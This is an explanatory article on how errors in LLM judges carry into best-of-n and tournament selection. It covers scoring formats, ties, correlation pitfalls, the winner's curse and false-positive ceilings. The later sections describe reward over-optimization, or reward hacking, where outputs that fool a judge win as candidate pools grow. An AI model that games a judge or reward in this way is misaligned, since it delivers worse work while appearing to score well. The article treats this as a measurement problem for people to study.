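# Error propagation when an AI judge selects among model outputs

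## How a judge model picks one answer from many

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from text and writes its answers piece by piece, with some randomness at each step. It usually gives different answers when run twice on the same prompt, and one may be better than the other. Many AI systems therefore generate several answers, called *candidates*, and use a second model, the *judge*, to score or compare them. They return only the candidate the judge prefers. In the simplest version, *best-of-n*, the system samples n candidates and keeps the one the judge rates highest.

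Judges make mistakes, such as favouring an answer because it is long or comes first in the prompt. Error propagation is how much these mistakes affect the final choice. It depends partly on the kind of mistake and partly on the *selection rule*, the procedure that turns scores or comparisons into one winner.

### One selection from start to finish

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, describe a system in which a generator model writes eight solutions to a problem and a seven-match knockout tournament selects one. In each match, several judges compare two solutions, and each judge considers a single aspect, such as logical soundness. Each judge votes for the better solution or abstains. The solution with more votes advances, a random draw settles ties, and the winner of the final becomes the system's answer.

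One of Guan and Du's matches compared two solutions to a competition problem: in how many ways can the numbers 1 to 7 be arranged around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, if rotations count as different? The first solution gave 8 because it left out the seven positions that the number 7 can take. The second used almost the same reasoning but included that factor and gave the correct answer, 56. Four of the five judges preferred the second solution, and the fifth, which checked units, abstained. Guan and Du argue that a judge could easily miss the error when reading the first solution alone, but that seeing the two counts side by side exposes it.

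Each judge also receives every pair twice, with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour a candidate based on its position in the prompt (*position bias*). Choosing one answer from eight with five judges therefore takes 7 × 5 × 2 = 70 judgements. The judge can be less capable than the generator. In one set-up, Gemini-3.1-Pro wrote the solutions and Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older and lighter model, judged them.

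The selection rule can change the answer even when the candidates and the judge stay the same. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) compared four rules on six solutions to a Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament problem whose correct answer is 254, and each rule picked a different answer. A majority vote picked 128, the only answer that two solutions shared. Taking the highest individual score picked 0, which the judge had given full marks. A knockout tournament picked 2, after 254 lost an early match to 128. Their own rule, which combines the individual scores with all the pairwise comparisons, picked 254. They chose the problem to show their method at its best, so it doesn't indicate how often the rules disagree.

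### Judging formats

A judge can be a general language model working from written instructions, or a *reward model*, which is trained on examples of preferred answers to output a single number. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes three formats that work with either kind of judge. In *pointwise* judging, the judge scores each candidate alone. In *pairwise* judging, it picks the better of two candidates, sometimes with the option of a tie. In *listwise* judging, it ranks a whole set. A reward model scores one candidate at a time, so for pairwise and listwise judging a program compares or sorts the scores.

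Pointwise judging needs only n scores for n candidates. Under a typical prompt, reproduced in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. With so few possible scores, many candidates tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts with four candidates each and found that coarse scores tied 67% of the pairs. A selection rule then has to break those ties using something unrelated to quality, usually chance.

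Pairwise judging makes the judge focus on the differences between two candidates, but it can require many comparisons. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight candidates make 28 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A knockout tournament needs only n − 1 comparisons for n candidates, but one wrong verdict can eliminate a good candidate. Listwise judging can need just one query, but the prompt grows with every candidate, and each candidate occupies a different position in it.

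Decent evidence suggests that comparing solutions helps. Guan and Du tested three generators on five sets of problems, and their tournament gave the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations. One of the methods it beat had judges use the same list of aspects to approve or reject each solution separately.

### Where systems use selection

The most direct use of a judge model is choosing an answer at run time. For instance, version 2.2 of the coding tool Cursor added a feature that evaluates several programming agents' attempts at one task and recommends the best (Cursor, *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*). Developers also use judges to filter training data, keeping only the generated answers that score well. In reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model to earn more reward, a judge can supply the reward in place of human labels. *Reward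 Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) surveys this practice. Judges also rank models by comparing two models' answers to the same questions, picking a winner each time, and tallying the wins.

Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, ranks them in a tournament. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Ranking agent" that compares hypotheses in pairs and keeps an Elo rating for each. Under Elo, a rating system from chess, the winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result is an upset. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. The agent compares leading hypotheses through simulated debates of several turns and lower-ranked ones in a single turn. Newer and higher-ranked hypotheses get priority for matches. Another component rewrites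 the leading hypotheses, and the tournament continues with the revised versions.

People still decide what happens next, but they choose from the top-ranked outputs. In the project's work on leukaemia, oncologists received thirty top-ranked drug proposals and chose five drugs for laboratory tests. Three of the drugs inhibited the cancer cells. Ratings, averaged over 203 research goals, rose steadily during a run, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems because the ratings are calculated from the judge's own verdicts. When experts ranked the outputs of four systems on 11 goals, Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ordering.

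### What goes into a score

To trace a mistake through a selection, it helps to split the judge's score for a candidate A into four parts:

score(A) = q(A) + b + e(A) + ε

Here q(A) is the candidate's true quality. The offset b is the same for every candidate answering the prompt; for example, a judge might mark all answers to hard questions harshly. The *persistent error* e(A) is specific to the candidate and recurs each time the judge scores it. The *noise* ε varies between queries and averages out over repeated ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the same decomposition but combine e(A) and ε into one term.

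The judge picks a winner by comparing scores within one prompt, so an offset that applies equally to every answer cancels. Suppose A has a true quality of 7 and B of 6.5, the judge marks both down by 1, and B gains 0.8 for being long. Ignoring noise, A scores 6 and B scores 6.3, so the worse answer wins. B would also win without the offset, by 7.3 to 7. Persistent error, such as the bonus for length, and noise can reverse the order of two answers, but the offset can't. On a scale with a maximum score, a generous offset can push several answers to the maximum and create ties, though the ties come from rounding scores down to that maximum. The offset does matter when comparing scores across prompts. A developer who keeps every training answer that scores above 8 will keep too many answers to the prompts that the judge marks generously.

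*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured noise by having two judges score answers to 29 questions over 50 trials. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If that noise is roughly normal and independent, a candidate that is truly half a point better than another will lose about 28% of the time when each is scored once. The paper attributes the remaining 55% of the variance to real differences in quality, but this overstates them because that portion would also include offsets and persistent errors.

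Persistent error is harder to see because running the judge again reproduces it. Kishore (2026) shows this in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, using simulated ratings with known error sizes. Repeated runs of any one judge had a reliability of .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet the errors that reordered responses and stayed fixed from run to run had a combined variance of 0.28, compared with 0.11 for noise. Those proportions come from the simulation's design and may not hold for real judges.

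*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, measured how much judges' scores vary. Three judges' scores for the same output differed two to four times as much as one judge's scores did over ten runs. Some of that gap arose because one judge was more lenient than another, which doesn't affect selection because it shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount. The rest is disagreement that can change which output wins. If several judges share the same persistent error, comparing their scores will not reveal it.

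### The Bradley-Terry model

Pairwise verdicts need a model of their own, because the judge may give no scores. The standard one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assigns each candidate a single number, its strength, and makes the chance of winning a logistic function of the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers of equal strength each win 50% of the time. If A leads B by 1, A wins 73% of the time. If B also leads C by 0.5, B beats C 62% of the time. These two leads determine the third, so under the model A leads C by 1.5 and must win 82% of the time. Elo ratings follow the same curve in different units, with a lead of 1 corresponding to about 174 points on the usual chess scale.

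Ideally, a candidate's strength equals its quality, and the model then describes a judge whose only flaw is noise. A good fit does not establish this, however. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the model also fits well when the judge systematically prefers concise answers or familiar formats. Each strength is then q + e instead of q, where q is the candidate's quality and e is the bonus it gets from the preference. If a worse candidate's bonus exceeds the difference in quality, that candidate becomes the favourite.

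The model cannot represent a systematic *cycle*, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, because three strengths cannot each be larger than the next all the way round. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives the exact condition, which is that the logarithms of the odds for each pair must sum to zero around any loop of candidates. If each candidate in the cycle beats the next 70% of the time, each log-odds is 0.85 and the total is 2.54, so no set of strengths reproduces the judge's behaviour. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three candidates the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair, so the judge's preferences are lost. Single verdicts can still form a loop by chance. With three equally strong candidates and one verdict per pair, this happens a quarter of the time.

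### Amplifying and correcting a flaw

A result depends on a flaw to the extent that the candidates' chances of winning would change if the flaw disappeared and all else stayed the same. A procedure *amplifies* the flaw if adding candidates, comparisons or judges increases that dependence, and *corrects* it if adding them reduces it.

It is easy to confuse this with another matter, whether the winner is better than a candidate drawn at random. A small constructed example keeps the two apart. Half of all candidates are correct and half are long, and length has nothing to do with correctness. The judge follows the Bradley-Terry model. Between two candidates of the same length, it prefers the correct one 75% of the time; between two that are equally correct, it prefers the long one 60% of the time. A knockout then gives these results:

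| Candidates | Winner is correct | Winner is long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 (one comparison) | 62% | 54% |
| 4 | 74% | 59% |
| 8 | 83% | 63% |

The winner of eight candidates is correct far more often than a random candidate. But the judge is also biased toward long answers. Without that bias, half the winners would be long at every pool size. A single comparison raises that share by 4 points and the eight-candidate knockout raises it by 13, so the knockout amplifies the bias while improving accuracy.

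Taking the majority of several independent verdicts can reduce errors caused by noise. If a judge picks the wrong candidate a quarter of the time because of noise alone, the majority of three independent verdicts is wrong only 16% of the time. A claim that a procedure amplifies or corrects errors is incomplete unless it specifies both the flaw that causes them and the quantity being increased, such as the number of verdicts.

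Accuracy gains like those of Guan and Du help show whether selection beats a random draw. To learn whether selection has amplified a flaw, an experimenter has to test for the flaw directly, for instance by swapping the order of two candidates or padding one with repetition, and count how often the final winner changes.

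## Why agreement with a reference does not guarantee good choices

Before developers let a judge choose answers, they usually test it against *reference labels*, an outside measure of quality such as human votes or checked answers. A common test correlates the judge's scores with the labels across thousands of candidate answers. The result runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship, and developers often accept a figure around 0.5. But this calculation pools the answers to every prompt, while a judge selecting an answer only compares answers to the same prompt. Much of the correlation can come from the judge giving high scores to all the answers on easy prompts, which doesn't help it choose among them.

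### Splitting a correlation in two

Let S be the judge's score for a candidate and O its reference label. Each equals the average for the prompt plus the candidate's deviation from that average:

S = S̄ + s and O = Ō + o

The deviations sum to zero within every prompt, so they have no covariance with the prompt averages. The covariance of S and O is therefore the covariance of the averages plus the covariance of the deviations. Dividing by the standard deviations of S and O gives:

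r = √(B_S × B_O) × r_between + √(W_S × W_O) × r_within

Here r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages, and r_within is the correlation of the deviations from those averages. B_S is the share of the variance in the judge's scores that lies between prompts, and W_S = 1 − B_S is the share within them. B_O and W_O are the same shares for the labels. The R Documentation page for the function *statsBy* gives an equivalent formula and warns against inferring the within-group correlation from the between-group one. Selection depends on r_within. Offsets cancel in selection and affect only the between-prompt part.

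A correlation across groups can even have the opposite sign from the correlation across individuals. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* gives the classic example, using the 1930 US census. Regions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.62), but foreign-born individuals were more likely to be illiterate than native-born people (0.12).

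Researchers in machine translation met the same problem with the automatic metrics that score translations. The field's annual workshop long computed a correlation for each source text and averaged the results, but in 2021 it computed a single correlation across all the translations, according to *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023). *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) shows that a metric can do well on this pooled correlation even if it can't distinguish between translations of the same text. One of the paper's 26 metrics uses only the source text, so it gives every translation of a text the same score. Its average correlation with human ratings within a source text was zero, but its pooled correlation was 0.26, which ranked it 13th, ahead of the long-established metric BLEU at 0.15.

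### Landesberg's test

Landesberg measured how much this matters for best-of-n, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Of the four candidates for each prompt, two came from Llama 3.3 70B with identical instructions, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. The judge, which Landesberg identifies as GPT-5, scored each candidate separately from 0 to 100.

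The judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Under the formula above, the within-prompt part contributes √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06, to the overall correlation. If the judge could not rank answers to the same prompt at all and everything else stayed the same, the overall correlation would still be 0.41.

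Two other measures look directly at the choices. *Top-1 accuracy* is how often the judge picks the candidate with the highest reference label. *Recovery* is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best candidate − random pick)

Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves, measured in average reference labels. Random choice scores 0% and a perfect judge scores 100%. Landesberg's judge recovered 21.0%, and its top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with 25% for random choice. The two measures can differ because top-1 accuracy counts a near miss as a full failure, while recovery depends on how far the chosen output's label falls below the best one.

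In the idealised case where quality and scores are normally distributed and scores never tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation, r_within. A candidate that scores z standard deviations above its prompt's average is expected to be r_within × z standard deviations better than average in quality. On average, the top score is as many standard deviations above the mean as the top quality is, so choosing the top-scoring candidate captures a fraction r_within of the possible gain. That would be 27% here. Actual recovery is lower, and Landesberg suggests ties as one reason.

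There is some doubt about which model produced these results. Landesberg took the labels from an earlier project without saying who or what assigned them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used what appear to be the same prompts and responses, with GPT-5 supplying the labels and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. If the later study reused both sets of scores, its judge was probably GPT-4.1-nano. This would help explain why GPT-5 recovered 79.8% in a follow-up on 40 prompts, and it would mean that the labels came from GPT-5 rather than from human votes. The gap between the two correlations remains either way, but 21.0% may be a poor estimate of what GPT-5 can do.

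Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. Overall correlation may therefore be a reasonable way to compare judges on one fixed set of candidates. It is much less useful for predicting how well a judge will choose, because its value depends heavily on the data.

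Agreement with a reference is also easy to raise without improving any choices. Landesberg recalibrated all five judges by passing their scores through an increasing function fitted to the labels. Overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery changed by only −0.3 percentage points, because an increasing function keeps the candidates in the same order.

Easy candidates inflate every measure, including recovery. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to the four candidates for each prompt, the main judge's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it was no better at separating the original four. Among pairs of responses it scored differently, the judge ranked 98.2% correctly when the pair included the bad response, but only 67.6% when both came from the original four.

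Real systems often draw all their candidates from one model, so the answers are very similar. Landesberg ran a small pilot with this setup, using four samples from Llama 3.3 70B for each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with labels from GPT-5.2, but its choices recovered only 2.2% of the possible gain. The 2.2% figure is imprecise because there were so few prompts, but a correlation of 0.70 would have reassured most developers.

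### Ties

Landesberg uses four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 to show how random tie-breaking can lower the value of the selected output. A perfect judge picks the one worth 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the expected result is their average, about 0.74, and recovery is zero. If only the best two tie for the top score, the expected result is 0.80 and recovery is 37%.

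Landesberg's judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores. In 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score.

A judge can give two answers the same score even when its probabilities favor one of them. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual procedure keeps only the most likely one. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8, and gives another a 70% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of a 6. Both receive a 7, though their average scores are 7.3 and 6.7. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the average was more accurate than using the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied for 17% of pairs, and the average picked the better answer in 72% of those. Giving GPT-4o 99 levels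 instead of nine did not reduce the ties.

The judge can also break ties by comparing two answers directly. Landesberg tried this on 7,000 pairs for which the judge had already scored each answer alone. The share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When the separate scores had tied but the labels differed, the judge almost always picked a winner in the direct comparison, and was right 78.5% of the time.

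These figures probably overstate the benefit. Choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and 500 of the pairs were controls that included the deliberately bad response, and the judge almost always got those right. It is also unclear which model was the judge. If the separate scores came from GPT-4.1-nano and the comparisons from GPT-5, part of the gain came from using a stronger judge.

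The best-of-four evidence on pairwise judging is mixed. On 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons gave 51.3% recovery, against 20.7% for separate scores, but hardly any of those prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six, comparing did worse than scoring. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% on 100 prompts, and GPT-5's from 79.8% to 68.6% on 40. Comparing also used at least twice as many tokens as scoring. Both samples are small, but they are reason enough not to assume that pairwise judging will help.

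### How the scoring format creates ties

*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to pick training data, isolated the effect of the question put to the judge. It used 4,000 prompts with 15,406 candidate answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of many models' outputs. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) assessed every candidate in five formats: accept or reject, a score from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a comparison with one fixed answer, and a tournament that compared every pair once. The reference labels were GPT-4's scores, so the study measures agreement with another model, not with people.

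With accept-or-reject verdicts, two or more outputs tied for the top score in 77–78% of prompts, depending on the judge. The range was 60–66% with scores from 1 to 5 and 40–47% with scores from 0 to 100. Across combinations of judge and scoring format, the format accounted for 97% of the variation in how often scores tied, and the judge for 0.4%. Some ties are unavoidable, since a verdict with only two possible values must tie at least half of all pairs.

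The judges used only 33 to 37 of the values on the 0–100 scale and strongly favoured multiples of five. Four scores (85, 75, 45 and 65) made up 70% of DeepSeek's output. Gondara and colleagues calculate that the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels, two to three times as many as the 1–5 scale.

Fewer ties don't guarantee better choices. The tournament left the top score tied in at most 10% of prompts, but its top-1 accuracy was lower than the 0–100 scale's for every judge, at least partly because of position bias.

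The usual statistics can hide the cost of ties. *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings pair by pair. The version called tau-a subtracts the number of pairs that the rankings order differently from the number they order alike, then divides by the total number of pairs. Tau-b has the same numerator but a smaller denominator when there are ties:

tau-b = (agreements − disagreements) / √((n − t_S) × (n − t_O))

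In an example from Gondara and colleagues, the reference ranks a above b above c, and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge agrees with the reference on two of the three pairs and ties a with b. Tau-a divides the two agreements by the total number of pairs, which gives 2/3. Tau-b divides them by the square root of the product of the number of pairs the judge doesn't tie and the number the reference doesn't tie, which gives 2/√(2 × 3), or about 0.82. Yet the system returns the best candidate only half the time, because it chooses between a and b at random.

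With DeepSeek as judge, the two versions rank the three scoring formats in opposite orders:

| Format | Top score tied | Tau-b | Tau-a | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 78% | 0.55 | 0.22 | 50.5% |
| 1 to 5 | 60% | 0.53 | 0.34 | 58.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 45% | 0.52 | 0.38 | 60.7% |

Random choice would score 35.7% on top-1 accuracy here, because some prompts have several equally good best answers. Tau-a gives the same order as top-1 accuracy but can't replace it. If the judge in the example accepted only a, the system would return the best candidate every time, but tau-a would still be 2/3 and tau-b would still be 0.82.

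### What an audit should report

An audit of a selecting judge should first report recovery and top-1 accuracy, with the top-1 accuracy of random choice for comparison. The number and source of the candidates should match those in the system that will use the judge. The audit should also report how often candidates tie for the top score and how the system handles ties, since a high tie rate suggests that the scoring format may be causing poor choices. Within-prompt correlation and tau-a help with diagnosis. Gondara and colleagues add that developers should publish the exact wording of the scoring format. Developers should publish the source of the reference labels with it. The report can still include overall correlation for readers who want to compare models' average scores across many prompts.

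No single correlation threshold separates good judges from bad ones. Landesberg suggests that best-of-four becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4, where recovery should reach roughly half. But the main judge recovered only 21.0% at a correlation of 0.27, even though the curve behind that suggestion predicts 25% at just 0.17. Measuring recovery directly is safer and needn't require thousands of labelled prompts. Using labels for a tenth of the 5,000 prompts, Landesberg estimated recovery at 23.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.3% to 29.1%. That is precise enough to show that the judge beat random choice but fell far short of the best available answers.

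## What happens when the highest score wins

An audit with four candidates per prompt measures only how well a judge picks from four. With sixteen or sixty-four candidates, the judge has more good answers to choose from, but also more answers that it scores too highly. Which effect is larger depends mostly on the few answers with the highest scores.

### The winner's curse

Suppose the quality of the candidates for one prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_q. The judge adds an independent error, also normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ_e. The *reliability* of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from quality:

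λ = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

Let m_n be the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for sixteen. The winning score then leads the average score by m_n × √(σ_q² + σ_e²). On average, a fraction λ of any candidate's lead reflects quality and the rest is error, so the winner's lead splits into two parts:

true gain = m_n × σ_q × √λ

overstatement = m_n × σ_e × √(1 − λ)

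If quality and error have equal variances, λ is one half and the two parts are equal. In standard deviations of quality above the average candidate, the results are:

| Candidates | Best candidate's quality | Winner's quality | Winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 3.55 |

This is the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The judge's errors average zero over all candidates but not over winners, because an error in a candidate's favor helps it win. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the same formula for best-of-n and notes that it applies to all of the judge's error, including the part that repeated scoring doesn't remove. A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

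The winner of sixteen candidates is still better here than the winner of four, and best-of-n selection captures 71% of the possible gain at every pool size. But the selection error also grows with the pool. The winner falls short of the best candidate by 0.30 standard deviations in a pool of four and by 0.52 in a pool of sixteen.

A developer who reports the winner's score as its quality will overstate that quality, and by more as n grows. Shrinking each score toward the prompt's average by the factor λ removes the overstatement on average. This can change the winner only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the average is 5, A scores 8 with a reliability of 0.8, and B scores 9 with a reliability of 0.5. The shrunken scores are 7.4 for A and 7.0 for B, so A is the better choice.

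### When more candidates make the result worse

In the normal case, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Without that property, selection can do harm.

Let u be a candidate's score quantile, so that a candidate at u = 0.9 outscores 90% of the generator's outputs. It beats n − 1 random rivals with probability u^(n−1). Since any of the n candidates could be the winner, best-of-n gives quantile u a weight of n × u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a random draw. If g(u) is the average quality of outputs at that quantile, then:

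expected quality of the winner = ∫₀¹ g(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

With 16 candidates, an output at the top of the scale is 16 times as likely to be selected as it would be if the choice were random, and the median output is about 0.0005 times as likely. The winner comes from the top 10% of scores 81% of the time. With 64 candidates, it comes from the top 1% of scores 47% of the time. A judge can therefore be right about nearly all outputs and still choose badly if it is wrong about the top 1%.

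Consider a generator with only three kinds of output. Mediocre ones (89%) have quality 0.5 and score 0.5. Good ones (10%) have quality 1 and score 0.8. The last 1% are worthless, with quality 0, but something about them fools the judge into a score of 1. The winner is worthless if the pool contains even one of these, and mediocre if every candidate is mediocre. Otherwise it is good. The expected quality is therefore:

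0.99ⁿ − ½ × 0.89ⁿ

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.647 |
| 16 | 0.783 | 0.774 |
| 64 | 0.895 | 0.525 |
| 256 | 0.985 | 0.076 |

Quality peaks near 16 candidates. From 61 candidates on, best-of-n does worse than returning a single random output, even though the winning score keeps rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimization or reward hacking.

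A standard audit would miss the problem. This judge's within-prompt correlation with quality is 0.68, nearly as high as the 0.70 that Landesberg measured for GPT-5.2. The judge recovers 80% of the possible gain over random choice when it selects from four candidates, but −4% when it selects from 64, which is slightly worse than random choice. The bad outputs appear in only 4% of four-candidate pools, so an auditor who tests best-of-four will rarely see them.

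### The ceiling for a pass/fail judge

Some judges only accept or reject candidates. Unit tests, for example, run a program on sample inputs and check its outputs. The system then picks at random among the candidates that pass.

Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, a the share of wrong candidates that pass (the false-positive rate), and f the share of correct candidates that fail (the false-negative rate). As n grows, it becomes almost certain that something passes. The winner's accuracy then approaches the share of passing candidates that are correct:

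ceiling = p(1 − f) / (p(1 − f) + (1 − p)a)

Passing the judge multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by (1 − f)/a, where f is the share of correct candidates the judge rejects and a is the share of incorrect ones it accepts. If both error rates are 10%, the factor is 9. When 30% of candidates are correct, the odds rise from 3:7 to 27:7, which limits accuracy to about 79%. When only 5% are correct, the odds rise from 1:19 to 9:19, and the limit is about 32%. In the 30% case, accuracy reaches 65% with four candidates and 79% with sixteen, after which more sampling adds almost nothing.

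False positives reduce accuracy more than false negatives do. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues prove in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) that false positives alone put a ceiling on accuracy, whereas false negatives alone only slow the approach to perfect accuracy. But when both occur, false negatives also lower the ceiling. In the 30% case, the ceiling is 81% with no false negatives and 68% if the judge rejects half of the correct answers.

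Agrawal and colleagues also report error rates for process reward models, which judge each step of a solution. Qwen-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps and 69% of wrong ones, while GenPRM-7B accepted 52% of correct steps and 26% of wrong ones. Qwen-PRM-7B had the higher overall benchmark score, 65.5 to 50.5. But if the same rates held for whole answers, and 30% of those answers were correct, the ceiling would be 37% for Qwen-PRM-7B and 46% for GenPRM-7B, so the judge with the lower benchmark score would make the better choices. These figures are only illustrations, because whole answers contain many steps.

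Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested the ceiling on programming tasks. They sampled programs from models of varying ability and kept those that passed a benchmark's standard unit tests. They then used a larger set of hidden tests to determine which were correct. One false positive was a function meant to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. The standard tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers.

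Weaker models produced more of these false positives. For many weaker models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unselected program from GPT-4o, and sampling more programs could not close that gap.

In a second experiment, the system stopped at the first program that passed, or returned nothing if none passed within a set number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues gave it 1 point for a correct program and deducted points for a false positive, an incorrect program that passed. When the deduction was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models.

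When a model retries until a program passes the tests, later passes are less likely to be correct because most of the tasks left are hard. In a simplified calculation for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. With those figures, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, while one that passes on the third is correct only 42% of the time. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt isn't worth making.

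This decline depends on the penalty, since without one, extra attempts never reduce the number of tasks solved. For the Code Llama and Command models, false positives rose slowly, and the best limit on attempts was often much higher than for other models. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain this difference.

### Measuring over-optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first released in 2022, made the first careful measurements of over-optimization with graded scores. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold-standard" reward model took the place of people. Its labels trained a second reward model, the proxy. The proxy then chose the winners and the gold model scored them. For best-of-n, the gold score followed a simple curve:

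gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the generator's normal outputs. The first term, α × d, grows at roughly the same pace as the true gain in the normal case. The second term eventually outweighs it, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, which made the curves predictable. Larger generators gained less from selection but showed about as much over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the earlier study also varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for it. Because the gold standard was itself a model, these curves can't establish where scores from human judges would have started to fall.

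Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the damage in theory. Let ε² be the judge's average squared error over the generator's ordinary outputs. The quantile weight never exceeds n, so best-of-n returns no output more than n times as often as plain sampling does. The winner's average squared error is therefore at most n × ε², and its average error at most √n × ε. On a scale from 0 to 1, and ignoring constant factors, their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good reference policy is:

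shortfall ≲ C × log(1/ε)/n + √n × ε

C is larger when the generator rarely produces the kind of answer that the reference policy gives. As n grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, while the second rises because the judge's errors have more influence. Balancing the two terms gives a best n that grows roughly as ε^(−2/3), so halving the judge's error raises the best n by about 60%. The bound describes the worst case, but Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which the shortfall does grow as √n × ε.

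In the three-output example, ε² is only 0.014, and most of that comes from the worthless 1%. Yet with 64 candidates the bound allows the winner's average error to reach 0.95, almost the whole scale.

Huang and colleagues observed the same decline on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They drew thousands of answers per problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini and used four reward models to select among them. With 8,192 candidates, the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with unselected answers, while the largest raised it by 13.1%.

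### Halder and Pehlevan's model

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve with formulas. Each answer is a number. The generator makes k guesses, and the judge scores each one by how close it is to the judge's own target. The full model is a linear regression with many inputs, but a single number is enough to show the mechanism.

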